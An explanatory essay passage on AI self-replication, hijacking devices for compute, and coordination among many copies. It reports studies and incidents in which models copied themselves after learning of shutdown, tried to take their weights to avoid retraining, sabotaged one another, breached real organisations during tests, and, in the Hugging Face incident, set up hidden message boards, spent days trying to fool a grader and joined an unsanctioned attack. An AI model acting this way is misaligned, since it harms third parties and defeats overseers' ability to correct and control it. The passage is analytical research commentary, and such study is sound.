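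Copies could also get access by posing as people. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the institute's tests of this ability. In one task, the model opens an Amazon cloud account and gets through simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it makes a selfie and a matching fake identity document to fool a simple "know your customer" check, the kind banks use. Passing such a check once isn't enough for growth, because a provider can later close the account and keep the prepaid rent.

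According to Qu and colleagues, the population lasts only if copies start up faster than they are shut down. In the 16% row of the table, the H100 population could lose about 2.4% of its copies a day before it began to shrink, and the phone population about 7.5%. Fast growth therefore makes a population harder to remove, although more copies leave more payments and accounts for investigators to find.

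A copy could also use a human front. Luna, the AI that runs a San Francisco boutique, needed one even with its developers' full support. People at Andon Labs signed the lease and helped with permits, and the company formally employs the shop's staff, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). An agent can also hire strangers for physical tasks through websites such as RentaHuman. They can cheat it, though, and it can't easily sue them, because courts don't recognise software as a legal person.

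The copies could avoid the cloud companies by buying old phones and laptops, which plenty of people sell, and few sellers ask what the buyer wants them for. But somebody has to receive the phones, plug them in, connect them to the internet and install the AI. Delivery takes days, so the copies couldn't achieve the 1.4-day doubling time however much they earned. A warehouse with a million phones would draw 5 MW, which an electricity company would notice. The copies would also still need customers and somewhere to keep their money.

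### Copies with an owner

None of these checks would hinder a company that runs copies for its own profit, because it already has bank accounts, staff and contracts and can order more machines. It can also borrow the money before the copies earn anything. Elon Musk said in 2026 that SpaceX had secured $40 billion in debt for graphics chips and AI data centres, according to Asianet Newsable.

At $2.74 an hour, $40 billion would rent about 1.7 million H100s for a year. Self-funding copies that started with one card and doubled every 29 days would need about 20 months to reach that number, even if pay and rents did not change. They would also compete with companies that could borrow money, both in bidding for chips and in selling the same kind of work.

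## Could copies take over computers they do not own?

A copy running on a hijacked computer doesn't need an income. Criminals have hijacked other people's devices for decades, and their record gives some idea of how many an AI might take over and how long it could keep them.

### Networks of hijacked devices

A botnet is a network of devices that a criminal controls without their owners' knowledge. One of the largest is Badbox 2.0, which includes many cheap Android boxes for streaming television. It had over 10 million devices when Google sued its operators in July 2025, according to Claremont Graduate University's *BADBOX 2.0 Case Study* (2025). KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that Google and the FBI were still looking for the people behind it six months later. Many of the boxes already contained the operators' software when people bought them, so the operators hadn't needed to spread it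 from device to device.

A newer botnet, Kimwolf, has infected more than 2 million devices, again mostly Android TV boxes. It had been active since at least August 2025, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Kimwolf Android botnet infects over 2M devices via residential proxies*, and SecurityWeek reported especially fast growth over two months. Researchers saw about 12 million internet addresses linked to Kimwolf each week, but one home can use several addresses in that time, so the security firm Synthient cautiously estimated just over 2 million devices. When the US Justice Department broke up the 911 S5 botnet in 2024, it counted 19 million addresses, but these had built up over years and may also overstate the number of devices.

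Botnets can survive long after people discover them. Defenders took down Kimwolf's control servers several times and it came back, according to Digital Watch's *Android botnet Kimwolf infects nearly two million smart devices*. Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, infected millions of Windows computers. An industry group soon blocked most of the addresses it was meant to get instructions from, and its makers never did much with it, but some machines were still infected a decade later. Criminals also steal from each other. In January 2026, Kimwolf's operators shared a screenshot suggesting that they had broken into the control panel of another botnet, Badbox 2.0. An AI that lived on stolen machines would have to defend them against other thieves as well as the police.

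Most botnets use little of each device's computing power. Kimwolf's operators, for example, earn money from fraudulent app installations, from selling the use of owners' internet connections and from flooding websites with traffic. Cryptocurrency mining is a closer comparison, because a miner, like a language model, keeps the processor busy for as long as it runs. In early 2018, a mining botnet called Smominru had about half a million Windows machines and had earned roughly $3 million, or about $6 per machine. A human-level AI would make a stolen computer worth far more, so more people would try to steal computers.

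Even Badbox 2.0 has only about 1% of the devices needed for a billion copies.

### Which machines could run a useful model?

Streaming boxes are plugged in all day and often idle, but cheap ones have only 1 to 4 GB of memory. A model with 2 GB of weights would leave little or no room for anything else. The boxes are also slow. Suppose, for illustration, that one has enough memory and can read 10 GB a second from it. It could then write at most 5 tokens a second, or 432,000 a day. If a day's work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, ten million such boxes could replace 540,000 to 5.4 million people. But if human-level work takes as much arithmetic as Epoch AI's median for GPT-5 implies, they could replace only about 22,000.

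Phones are faster and have more memory, but their owners look at them all day and would notice if the phone was warm and its battery kept draining. A copy that ran only while the phone charged overnight would be less noticeable, but it would get much less done.

Gaming PCs are much better suited to this, but an RTX 4090 graphics card draws up to 450 W. Running one at full power day and night would add about $49 a month to the owner's electricity bill at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the fan noise would be hard to ignore. A phone or streaming box running at 5 W would add about 50 cents a month.

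Data-centre chips would be the most useful hardware for the copies to take over, but companies also have the most reason to monitor them. An H100 rents for about $66 a day, so someone will probably investigate if one is busy without a paying customer.

### Can current models copy themselves?

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai ran the first widely discussed tests, reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). The researchers told two open models to set up running copies of themselves on the machine the models were already using. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten trials and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in five. Neither model ever refused. In one failed trial, the agent shut down the program that ran its own model while trying to fix a fault.

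Critics pointed out that computer viruses have copied themselves for decades. The models also started on a machine with eight data-centre chips and a folder that held their weights and code, so they mainly had to duplicate a setup that already worked.

The Fudan group reported a harder test in Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. Each of 32 models had ten attempts to set up a copy on what looked like a second machine but was a sealed-off part of the same server. The researchers supplied login details and a chip with 80 GB of memory, but deliberately left some necessary software off the installation list. Eleven models succeeded at least once. The best two each succeeded in seven of their ten attempts, and a model with 14 billion weights, small enough for a personal computer, succeeded in three. Models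 with better general test scores tended to succeed more often (correlation 0.69).

So by early 2025, some fairly small models could do the technical work of installing themselves. But neither test required them to find a machine, break into it or pay for it, and nobody was trying to stop them.

RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers more of the steps. Its tasks fall into four areas: getting a model's weights, getting computing power, setting up a copy, and keeping that copy running. UK AISI reports that on 11 of the 20 task groups, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded over 60% of the time. The leading models did best at getting money and computing power, and were weaker at setting up copies and keeping access to the machines.

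The tasks are simplified and scored separately, so no model had to do the whole sequence. A model with a 60% chance of success in each of the four areas would get through all four in a row only about 13% of the time. It could try again after a failure, but outside a test each failure might alert somebody.

### Breaking in and copying in one test

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the steps together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They gave each AI agent the address of a server they had built with one easily exploited weakness. The agent had to break in, install a model and the software needed to run it, and make sure the new copy answered requests.

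The researchers' headline rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Including those runs makes a large difference for some models:

| Model | Working copy, refusals excluded | Working copy, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 19% | 7% |
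| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

The higher rates are more relevant to a determined criminal, because anyone can download the Qwen models and retrain them to stop refusing. The lower rates better reflect what happens when somebody simply asks.

Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead of copying themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore left a weaker model on the computers it broke into, and that model would have been much less likely to succeed at the next break-in. How fast such a population grows depends mainly on the model being copied, however capable the first attacker is.

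The Qwen models did copy themselves. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B started in Canada with a single instruction and spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each new copy attacking the next server without human help. Each step took about 54 minutes on average. If every attempt took that long and a third succeeded, the number of copies would double roughly every 2.2 hours until suitable machines ran out.

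That single run makes the process look more reliable than it was. In a more controlled series with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19% at the first server, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. The researchers restarted each stage from a successful copy. With only one attempt per copy, a chain of three would have succeeded about once in a thousand tries. Many failures came after the break-in, when the agent ran out of working memory or the file transfer took too long. Better software around the model might fix those.

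The servers had none of the defences a company would normally use. They also stored login details in places where real websites rarely keep them, and each had enough memory for the model. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is finding suitable servers that are reachable and poorly protected, though they didn't test this.

### Would a model try?

A criminal could deliberately release a self-copying AI, even if the model would not have copied itself without being told to. Renting a chip that can run Qwen3.6-27B costs only $1 to $2 an hour.

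If an AI is acting on its own, it matters a great deal whether it would try to copy itself without being told to, and the evidence on this is mixed. UK AISI found no spontaneous attempts in its tests, but Pan and colleagues saw models copy themselves without an explicit instruction after discovering, during an unrelated task, that people intended to shut them down. Air and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given an opportunity, the model tried to take its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

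These experiments put the model in an unusual situation and made copying easy, so their percentages are weak evidence of how often a model would copy itself in ordinary use. They do show that a model can start copying itself as a step towards another goal. With millions of copies running, some would try this even if the behaviour were rare.

### When test agents reached real systems

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to outside organisations' systems. The incidents involved six runs and three models, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026). In the tests, Claude was asked to find hidden information in a simulated network and told that it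 had no internet connection, but a setup error had given it one.

In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data, and in some runs it continued after recognising that the system was probably real. In another case, software that Claude Mythos 5 had put online ran on 15 outside machines within about an hour. A third, internal model stopped when it concluded that it had reached a real company. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic later raised the count to four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner.

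The UK AI Security Institute reported a similar problem that month. In 10 of 122 runs of a security test, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with some of its safeguards switched off, took the other two. The activity went on from 25 to 28 July, and the institute contained it within about an hour of discovering it. All the attempts failed, and the institute knew of no real-world harm, according to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026).

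Nobody has reported a lasting copy of a model from any of these cases. Anthropic said that none of its models in the first three incidents tried to copy itself out, Kumari reports in *Anthropic says its AI models breached three companies during security tests*. The software that ran on 15 machines was an ordinary program that did not contain Claude's weights. So far this is mostly Anthropic's own account, though the company has since given the testing organisation METR wide access for an independent investigation.

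These incidents are still relevant to whether copies could take over computers they do not own. The agents reached real systems while doing an assigned task, without any plan to spread. Two of the organisations hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them. If the task had been to install a small model on each system, and the machines could run it, some installations might have gone unnoticed too.

### More copies, more witnesses

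Air and colleagues argue that copies could outrun defenders, since each replication took 30 to 60 minutes while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. But that median is for one victim, and a population that grows by theft has many. Suppose that organisations notice intruders independently and at a steady rate, with half of them noticing within 10 days. If copies have broken into *N* organisations, the chance that none of them notices on a given day is

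0.5^(*N* ÷ 10)

The chance that nobody has discovered the copies is one half if they have spread to 10 organisations, and about one in a thousand if they have spread to 100. They could still spread a long way before anyone first discovers them, especially if they doubled every few hours, but large numbers of them couldn't stay secret for long.

The Kimwolf botnet survived after it was noticed, and AI copies could be even harder to remove. Defenders often attack a botnet through the servers that send it instructions, but copies that can plan for themselves don't need such servers, so somebody would have to clean or disconnect every machine. In Air and colleagues' tests, the agents also moved files in different ways and set up each copy differently, so defenders couldn't rely on one fixed pattern to find them.

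Copies of the same model will tend to find the same flaws, which is a weakness. Once defenders work out how one copy got in, they can protect every machine with that flaw. They can also run the same model on their own software and fix the flaws it finds before anyone attacks. If the model needs a data centre, defenders have another advantage, because they can legally run as many copies as they can pay for, while thieves are limited to the computing power they have stolen.

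Fixes take time to reach people, though. iOS 26 spread slowly, for example, and many cheap streaming boxes get few updates or none. Attackers need just one unfixed flaw. AI could speed up both finding flaws and writing fixes, but owners would still have to install the fixes, so the most dangerous period would probably be between the discovery of a flaw and the installation of its fix.

### What small hardware changes

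A self-copying model currently needs scarce machines. The larger Qwen model ran on two H100s, and its files took up about 119 GB. Sending them over a typical desktop connection, at 39 Mbit/s, takes nearly seven hours. Air and colleagues say that only a small share of the servers reachable over the internet have suitable chips.

Qwen3.6-27B comes closer to running on ordinary hardware. If its weights were rounded to about 4 bits each, they would take up roughly 15 GB and fit on a gaming graphics card. Air and colleagues therefore describe their result as within reach of consumer hardware, but they ran the model only on an 80 GB data-centre chip. The rounded version might make more mistakes, and one mistake can spoil a long task. An earlier Qwen model with 35 billion weights got full control of the server in 36% of the runs it didn't refuse but never produced a working copy.

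If a human-level AI could run on a phone, taking over other people's computers would become much easier. The file would be about the size of a film, and it could target billions of devices whose owners never check what is running on them. Defenders would no longer have the advantage of better machines, because a copy on a hijacked phone would be as capable as one in a company's security department. Removing the copies would depend on households and device makers, many of which act much more slowly than data-centre operators.

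A botnet of a billion devices would still be 100 times the size of Badbox 2.0, which had the unusual advantage of coming pre-installed. Modern phones are also harder to break into than streaming boxes, and Apple and Google can send fixes to most of them. If the AI needed so little computing power that any phone could run it, the two companies could put a copy on each phone to watch for intruders. That copy would take up much of the memory that a stolen copy would need.

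An attacker could also target the copy already on a computer by giving it new instructions, which wouldn't require sending any weights. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi in which a malicious text spread from one AI-powered application to another. A text like that takes up a few kilobytes, so it could travel far faster than a 2 GB model.

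## What could many copies do together that one could not?

Many copies could do more tasks at once, finish one task sooner, or reach a better answer than any of them would alone. They could do separate tasks without cooperating, but the other two gains depend on how well they divide the work and combine their results.

### More work, more speed or better answers

A million copies could each answer a different customer independently, and their total output would grow in proportion to their number until there were no more questions to answer. People already use agents this way. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by June the heaviest 1% of the company's own daily users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day, spread over several agents.

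Finishing a single task sooner is harder, because some steps have to wait for others. Suppose *n* copies can share a fraction *f* of a job, while one copy has to do the rest step by step. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the group is faster than a single copy by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *n*)

If 95% of a job can be split among the copies, a hundred of them finish it about 17 times as fast as one. A billion finish it only 20 times as fast, because the remaining 5% takes as long as it would with one copy. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, notes that extra processors can instead be used to solve a larger problem in more detail, since the part that can be split usually grows with the problem and the rest doesn't.

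A group may also find answers that one copy would miss, partly because each copy has its own working memory. Anthropic gives this as a reason for using several Claude agents in its research tool. Each agent explores a different part of the question and passes only the most important points to a lead agent. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) lists similar products, such as Grok 4 Heavy, which puts several agents on the same task. Ten agents that can each hold 64,000 tokens can read 640,000 between them. But the lead agent never sees most of that text, so it can miss a connection between two facts that different agents left out of their summaries. Yudkowsky had this problem in mind when he compared a thousand scientists with one who had read everything.

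In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a system could far surpass human minds. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly cleverer.

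Copying alone can produce only collective superintelligence. It doesn't make any copy cleverer, or make it think faster, which takes better chips or software. Bostrom thought a collective might become a single mind if its members were connected closely enough, but copies that send each other text messages aren't nearly that closely connected. Even collective superintelligence isn't guaranteed. Humanity already has billions of minds working together, so a billion human-level copies would have to be much better organised than people are, or much faster, to far outperform it.

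### Why copies might work together well

The copies would probably be better organised than a group of humans. Sotala sorts the possible advantages of digital minds into four groups: better hardware, the ability to improve themselves, cooperation, and freedom from human biases. He counts easy copying, shared goals, clearer communication and the transfer of skills as parts of cooperation.

The argument about goals builds on the economist Mancur Olson's explanation of why large groups of self-interested people often fail to produce things that would benefit all of them. Each person's contribution makes almost no difference, so each is tempted to let the others do the work. Copies that cared only about a common goal wouldn't be tempted, and they wouldn't need contracts or police to keep each other honest. They might also misunderstand each other less, because a word would mean the same thing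 to all of them. If one copy could store a skill it had learned as a separate module, it could send the module to the rest. Sotala warns that most of these advantages depend on how easy it is to understand and modify a digital mind. The inner workings of today's models are hard to understand, though the add-on weights that Google uses in Chrome are a simple version of a skill module.

The economist Phil Trammell makes a similar case for AI researchers in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He points out that new copies can start with the same weights and notes, and can share code and experiment logs without years of education. Presumably they also won't leave to found a competing company. He expects the switch from human to AI researchers to bring a large, one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together.

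The most extreme version of the argument concerns groups whose members accept being deleted. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, called such groups of emulated human brains superorganisms. A company could save an emulated worker when she is rested and most productive, start a copy from that saved state for each short task, and delete the copy when the task was done. Shulman thought this might increase output several times over on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also teach millions of copies by different methods, keep those that learned best and delete the rest.

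Deletion would also protect the group's loyalty. Copies that start with identical values may come to disagree as their experiences differ, so the group would replace each one with a fresh copy before its values had time to change. Shulman thought some people would accept being deleted and replaced in this way. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier accepts the risk of death. If copying pushed wages down to the cost of computing, even a modest productivity advantage would let a superorganism outbid emulations that refused deletion.

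Language models already work partly like this. Every copy starts from the same saved weights, and developers end sessions all the time without asking for the model's consent. But each restart loses whatever the old copy learned on the job. The old copy can leave notes, and these may bring back the changes that the restart was meant to prevent. For example, a copy that has picked up a new goal could write it down for its successor.

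### Same weights, different orders

Two copies of a model can have conflicting goals simply because they were given different instructions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model worked on a shared machine, each with instructions to translate the same Python program into a different language. None of them started with any information about the others.

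With every model Anthropic tested, the copies quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down each other's programs, and disguised their own code as somebody else's. Anthropic ran 120 trials with each model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of trials ended in a truce, sometimes after one copy had locked the others out. Most trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or had not ended after four hours. The copies had identical weights, so the conflict came entirely from their instructions and what each had seen.

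An owner can avoid the most obvious clashes between copies by giving them all the same aim. This is easiest when one company runs all the copies in its own data centres. If the copies run on people's phones with the phone owners' consent, they serve a billion owners who compete for the same jobs, flats and customers. Further training can also divide the copies, because those whose weights change in different ways are no longer quite the same AI.

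Similar habits don't guarantee cooperation either. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. The agents could talk to each other, and they all settled on the same strategy, then all betrayed each other at the same time and lost much of their reward. In another game, three to eight agents sold the same product and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic took away every direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. So copies may coordinate without talking, but whether that benefits them or anybody else depends on the situation.

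### When every copy makes the same mistake

Copies that think alike also tend to make the same mistakes. When Anthropic started 30 agents together on one programming project, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". These coincidences are harmless, but acting alike caused problems in an experiment where agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they all decided to send requests many times a second, and in one run the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

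Trammell writes that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it.

A vote shows how much this matters. Suppose the copies vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 70% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the mistakes tend to cancel, and a majority of 101 copies is right more than 99.99% of the time. Now suppose that on a share *c* of questions all the copies give the same answer, right or wrong, and that on the other questions they err independently. The correlation between any two copies' errors is then equal to *c*, and the majority is right with probability

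0.7 × *c* + *M* × (1 − *c*)

where *M* is the majority's accuracy when errors are independent.

| Correlation between errors | 1 copy | 3 copies | 11 copies | 101 copies | A billion copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 78% | 92% | over 99.99% | almost 100% |
| 0.2 | 70% | 77% | 88% | 94% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 74% | 81% | 85% | 85% |
| 0.8 | 70% | 72% | 74% | 76% | 76% |

At a correlation of 0.5, a billion copies do no better than 101 copies. Correlation also limits the benefit of averaging numerical estimates. If the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the average of a billion estimates is only as accurate as the average of five independent ones. The correlations in the table are illustrative, and the true figure will vary with the model and the question.

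Voting lowers accuracy on misleading questions. If each copy has a 40% chance of being right, a majority vote of 101 copies is right about 2% of the time, even when their errors are independent.

Voting is a poor way to use copies when answers are easy to check, as with a mathematical proof or a working break-in, because only one copy has to succeed. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with a hundred copies and almost 100% with a thousand. Correlation is a problem here too, because a thousand copies that all try the same dead end achieve no more than one.

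Developers could make copies less alike by giving them different information or training. Trammell expects AI teams will eventually be more varied in their thinking than human teams, because neural networks are easier to alter than brains. But this would reduce some of the advantages of being copies, because the more differently they think, the less they can rely on understanding each other immediately or wanting the same things.

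### What happens when developers add more agents

Anthropic tested groups of agents on tasks that need different amounts of cooperation. In one experiment, it gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source programs (whose code anyone can read). For comparison, it also had agents work separately, each on an assigned section of the code.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million. Within the core code, where the separate agents had to look, the two methods used roughly the same number of tokens per flaw. The overall figures, about 100,000 tokens per flaw for the group and 310,000 for the separate agents, overstate the benefit of cooperation because about half of the group's finds were outside the core code. But the group could look wherever flaws seemed easiest to find,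 and its members built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The group missed nine of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found. A group running the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

When agents look for flaws, one agent's mistake doesn't spoil another's search. Anthropic's next test was less forgiving of mistakes, with groups of 10 to 80 agents given 12 hours to build a fantasy game together. As the groups grew, a smaller share of the agents' proposed changes made it into the finished program. The share fell steeply for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, Sonnet agents proposed 876 changes and Opus agents proposed 980, but most were never added, often because they conflicted with another agent's changes.

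Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly by avoiding one another's files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 agents managed to share files and still get their changes accepted. Anthropic also tried assigning roles and making one agent chief executive, but neither made much difference. All the games were bad, even those from groups that merged their code smoothly. They had baffling controls and ran too fast or too slowly for a human player.

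Groups can also be worse than one agent at using what they know. In another of Anthropic's tests, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favored the wrong option. The facts needed to correct this were split among the agents, so each had to tell the others what only it knew. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

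Simply telling copies to trust each other more wouldn't solve this, because copies that share all their files also share their errors unless they check what they read. In a separate test, one of four sources lied to an agent, which could have caught the lies by comparing the sources' reports. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

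Parallel agents have nevertheless completed at least one large project. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) reports that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of code for about $20,000. Opus 4.6 is one of the models that did so badly on the fantasy game. A compiler suits agents much better because the C language has a detailed published standard and a program can test whether the compiler works, while it is much harder to test whether a game is fun.

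### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI organised themselves on a far larger scale, without anyone planning it. The company was running tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and bring back a piece of text called a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same internal store, and some discovered they could leave messages there by creating folders with long names.

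METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives the most detailed account. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on one internal research model, and most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the internal model as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and says the models were running with reduced safeguards.

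Many of the agents had impossible tasks because the flaw they were supposed to use didn't allow a break-in, so they looked for ways to cheat. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that within four hours the agents had a method for calculating the flag for every task without breaking into anything. However, they thought an automatic grader would read their records and reject calculated flags, so they spent days looking for a way to fool it.

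Nobody had given the agents roles. One agent took over the notes of an earlier agent that had the same task but less computing budget left, then sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop their peers from changing shared files, with uneven results. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. After another agent accidentally posted under somebody else's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, though at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

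The group could run experiments that a single agent could not. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it never sees the grading. Some agents left behind small programs that would message the board when the grader opened a certain file. One message revealed the start of the command that runs the grader.

Other agents ran tests on themselves that might end their run, so that the rest could learn from the result. When one failed to come back, others posted warnings on the board within about ten minutes not to try the same thing. These tests look a lot like the self-sacrifice in Shulman's superorganisms, and one agent even asked a volunteer to accept "permadeath". But many volunteers had little to lose, because their budget had nearly run out or they expected the grader to fail them anyway. Some hesitated and agreed only under pressure from the others.

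Discoveries spread quickly among the agents. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, it found a way to get files from a Hugging Face server. Once another agent had confirmed the method and posted it, hundreds left their tasks to join the attack, including over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and at least one refused to take part. METR found at most six cases in which an agent considered telling a human and none in which one tried to, whereas if 700 people had shared the secret, one of them would probably have leaked it.

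Their similarity also led them all to make the same mistake. OpenAI had never set up the check the agents were so worried about. According to METR, they could have got a perfect score just by submitting the flags they had calculated. They had read the research paper describing the test, assumed OpenAI's version worked the same way, and based days of work on that assumption. As the voting table suggests, adding agents does not correct an error they all share.

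It is unclear how much the cooperation achieved. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a lone agent of similar ability probably would not have. But the agents never found a general way to fool the grader in the period METR studied, and METR couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much distracted them. Individual agents made the key discoveries in the attack on Hugging Face, and there was no comparison group working without a message board. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, even though it was one of the models involved.

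The incident also doesn't show that copies in general would organise themselves like this. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. METR didn't investigate whether that explained their behaviour, or whether the same thing would happen in other settings.

Even 1,200 agents overloaded the board. By the evening of 9 July, a list of its contents took up 14 MB, or about 3.5 million tokens at four bytes each. Agents began setting up separate mailboxes because the main list was too long to read. A billion copies posting at the same rate per copy would produce nearly 60 billion messages and files in five days, and each copy could read only a tiny fraction of them.

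## How much faster would research go with far more researchers?

A factory owner who doubles everything, from machines to staff, can make at least twice as many goods by doing the same things twice. Trammell points out that doubling everything in research doesn't guarantee twice as many discoveries, because a second team that makes the same discovery as the first adds almost nothing. A billion copies would therefore speed up research only if they could do different useful work at the same time and combine their results.

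### A thousand times as many researchers

Economists often describe this with a single number, λ (lambda). If *E* is the amount of research labour, then

pace of progress = constant × *E*^λ

At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, the speedup is less than double because researchers repeat some of each other's work or get in each other's way, which economists call "stepping on toes". The values of λ in this table are only examples.

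| Number of researchers | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 2.5 times the pace | 5 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times as many | 16 times | 126 times | 1,000 times |
| 1,000,000 times as many | 250 times | 16,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

The range is very wide, and nobody has a good estimate of λ for AI research. Chan and colleagues suggest considering the reverse case, and argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if companies had a tenth of the researchers they have now. Progress would then run at 40% of today's pace if λ is 0.4, 20% if it is 0.7 and 10% if it is 1. Any of these could count as a dramatic slowdown, and the effect of cutting staff to a tenth is weak evidence about the effect of having a thousand times as many.

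Suppose a company with 2,000 human researchers gained 20 million AI researchers, the central estimate that Chan and colleagues gave for OpenAI. Its research workforce would grow about 10,000-fold. At λ = 0.4, progress would be 40 times as fast, so a year's worth of progress at the old rate would take nine days. At λ = 1, it would take 53 minutes, which is hard to believe because a single experiment can take much longer.

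### Faster copies and more copies

Under Amdahl's law, if a tenth of a project has to be done in sequence at the old speed, extra copies can't speed it up more than tenfold. The formula with λ has no such limit, so its results become less believable as the number of researchers grows.

Copies that think faster can partly overcome this limit. A project might take one person 100 weeks, including 10 weeks of steps that can't be divided among workers. A million copies working at human speed would need just over 10 weeks. If each copy thought ten times as fast as a person, they would need about one week, provided those steps were all thinking. If four of the 10 weeks were spent waiting for an experiment to finish, the faster copies would need about 4.6 weeks, and even infinitely fast copies would need four.

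So for research, it may be better to run fewer copies at a higher speed. Data centres have some freedom to do this, but phones have very little because their memory is so slow. A billion phones would therefore add many researchers, but none that think especially fast.

### Trammell's ceiling

In the standard models of economic growth, enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed, even with diminishing returns. Trammell argues that this is a mistake.

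His counterexample is a team trying to make a factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. Adding any number of today's engineers, with today's tools, wouldn't double the factory's productivity in the next ten minutes. They would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but somebody would have to build it first.

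Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. The amount of research labour that counts is then the smaller of two numbers: the researchers available, and the researchers that current tools can put to use at the same time. If the tools could use 100,000 researchers, a company with 20 million would get no more progress than one with 100,000. (These numbers are only an illustration, as Trammell's summary gives no estimate of the ceiling.)

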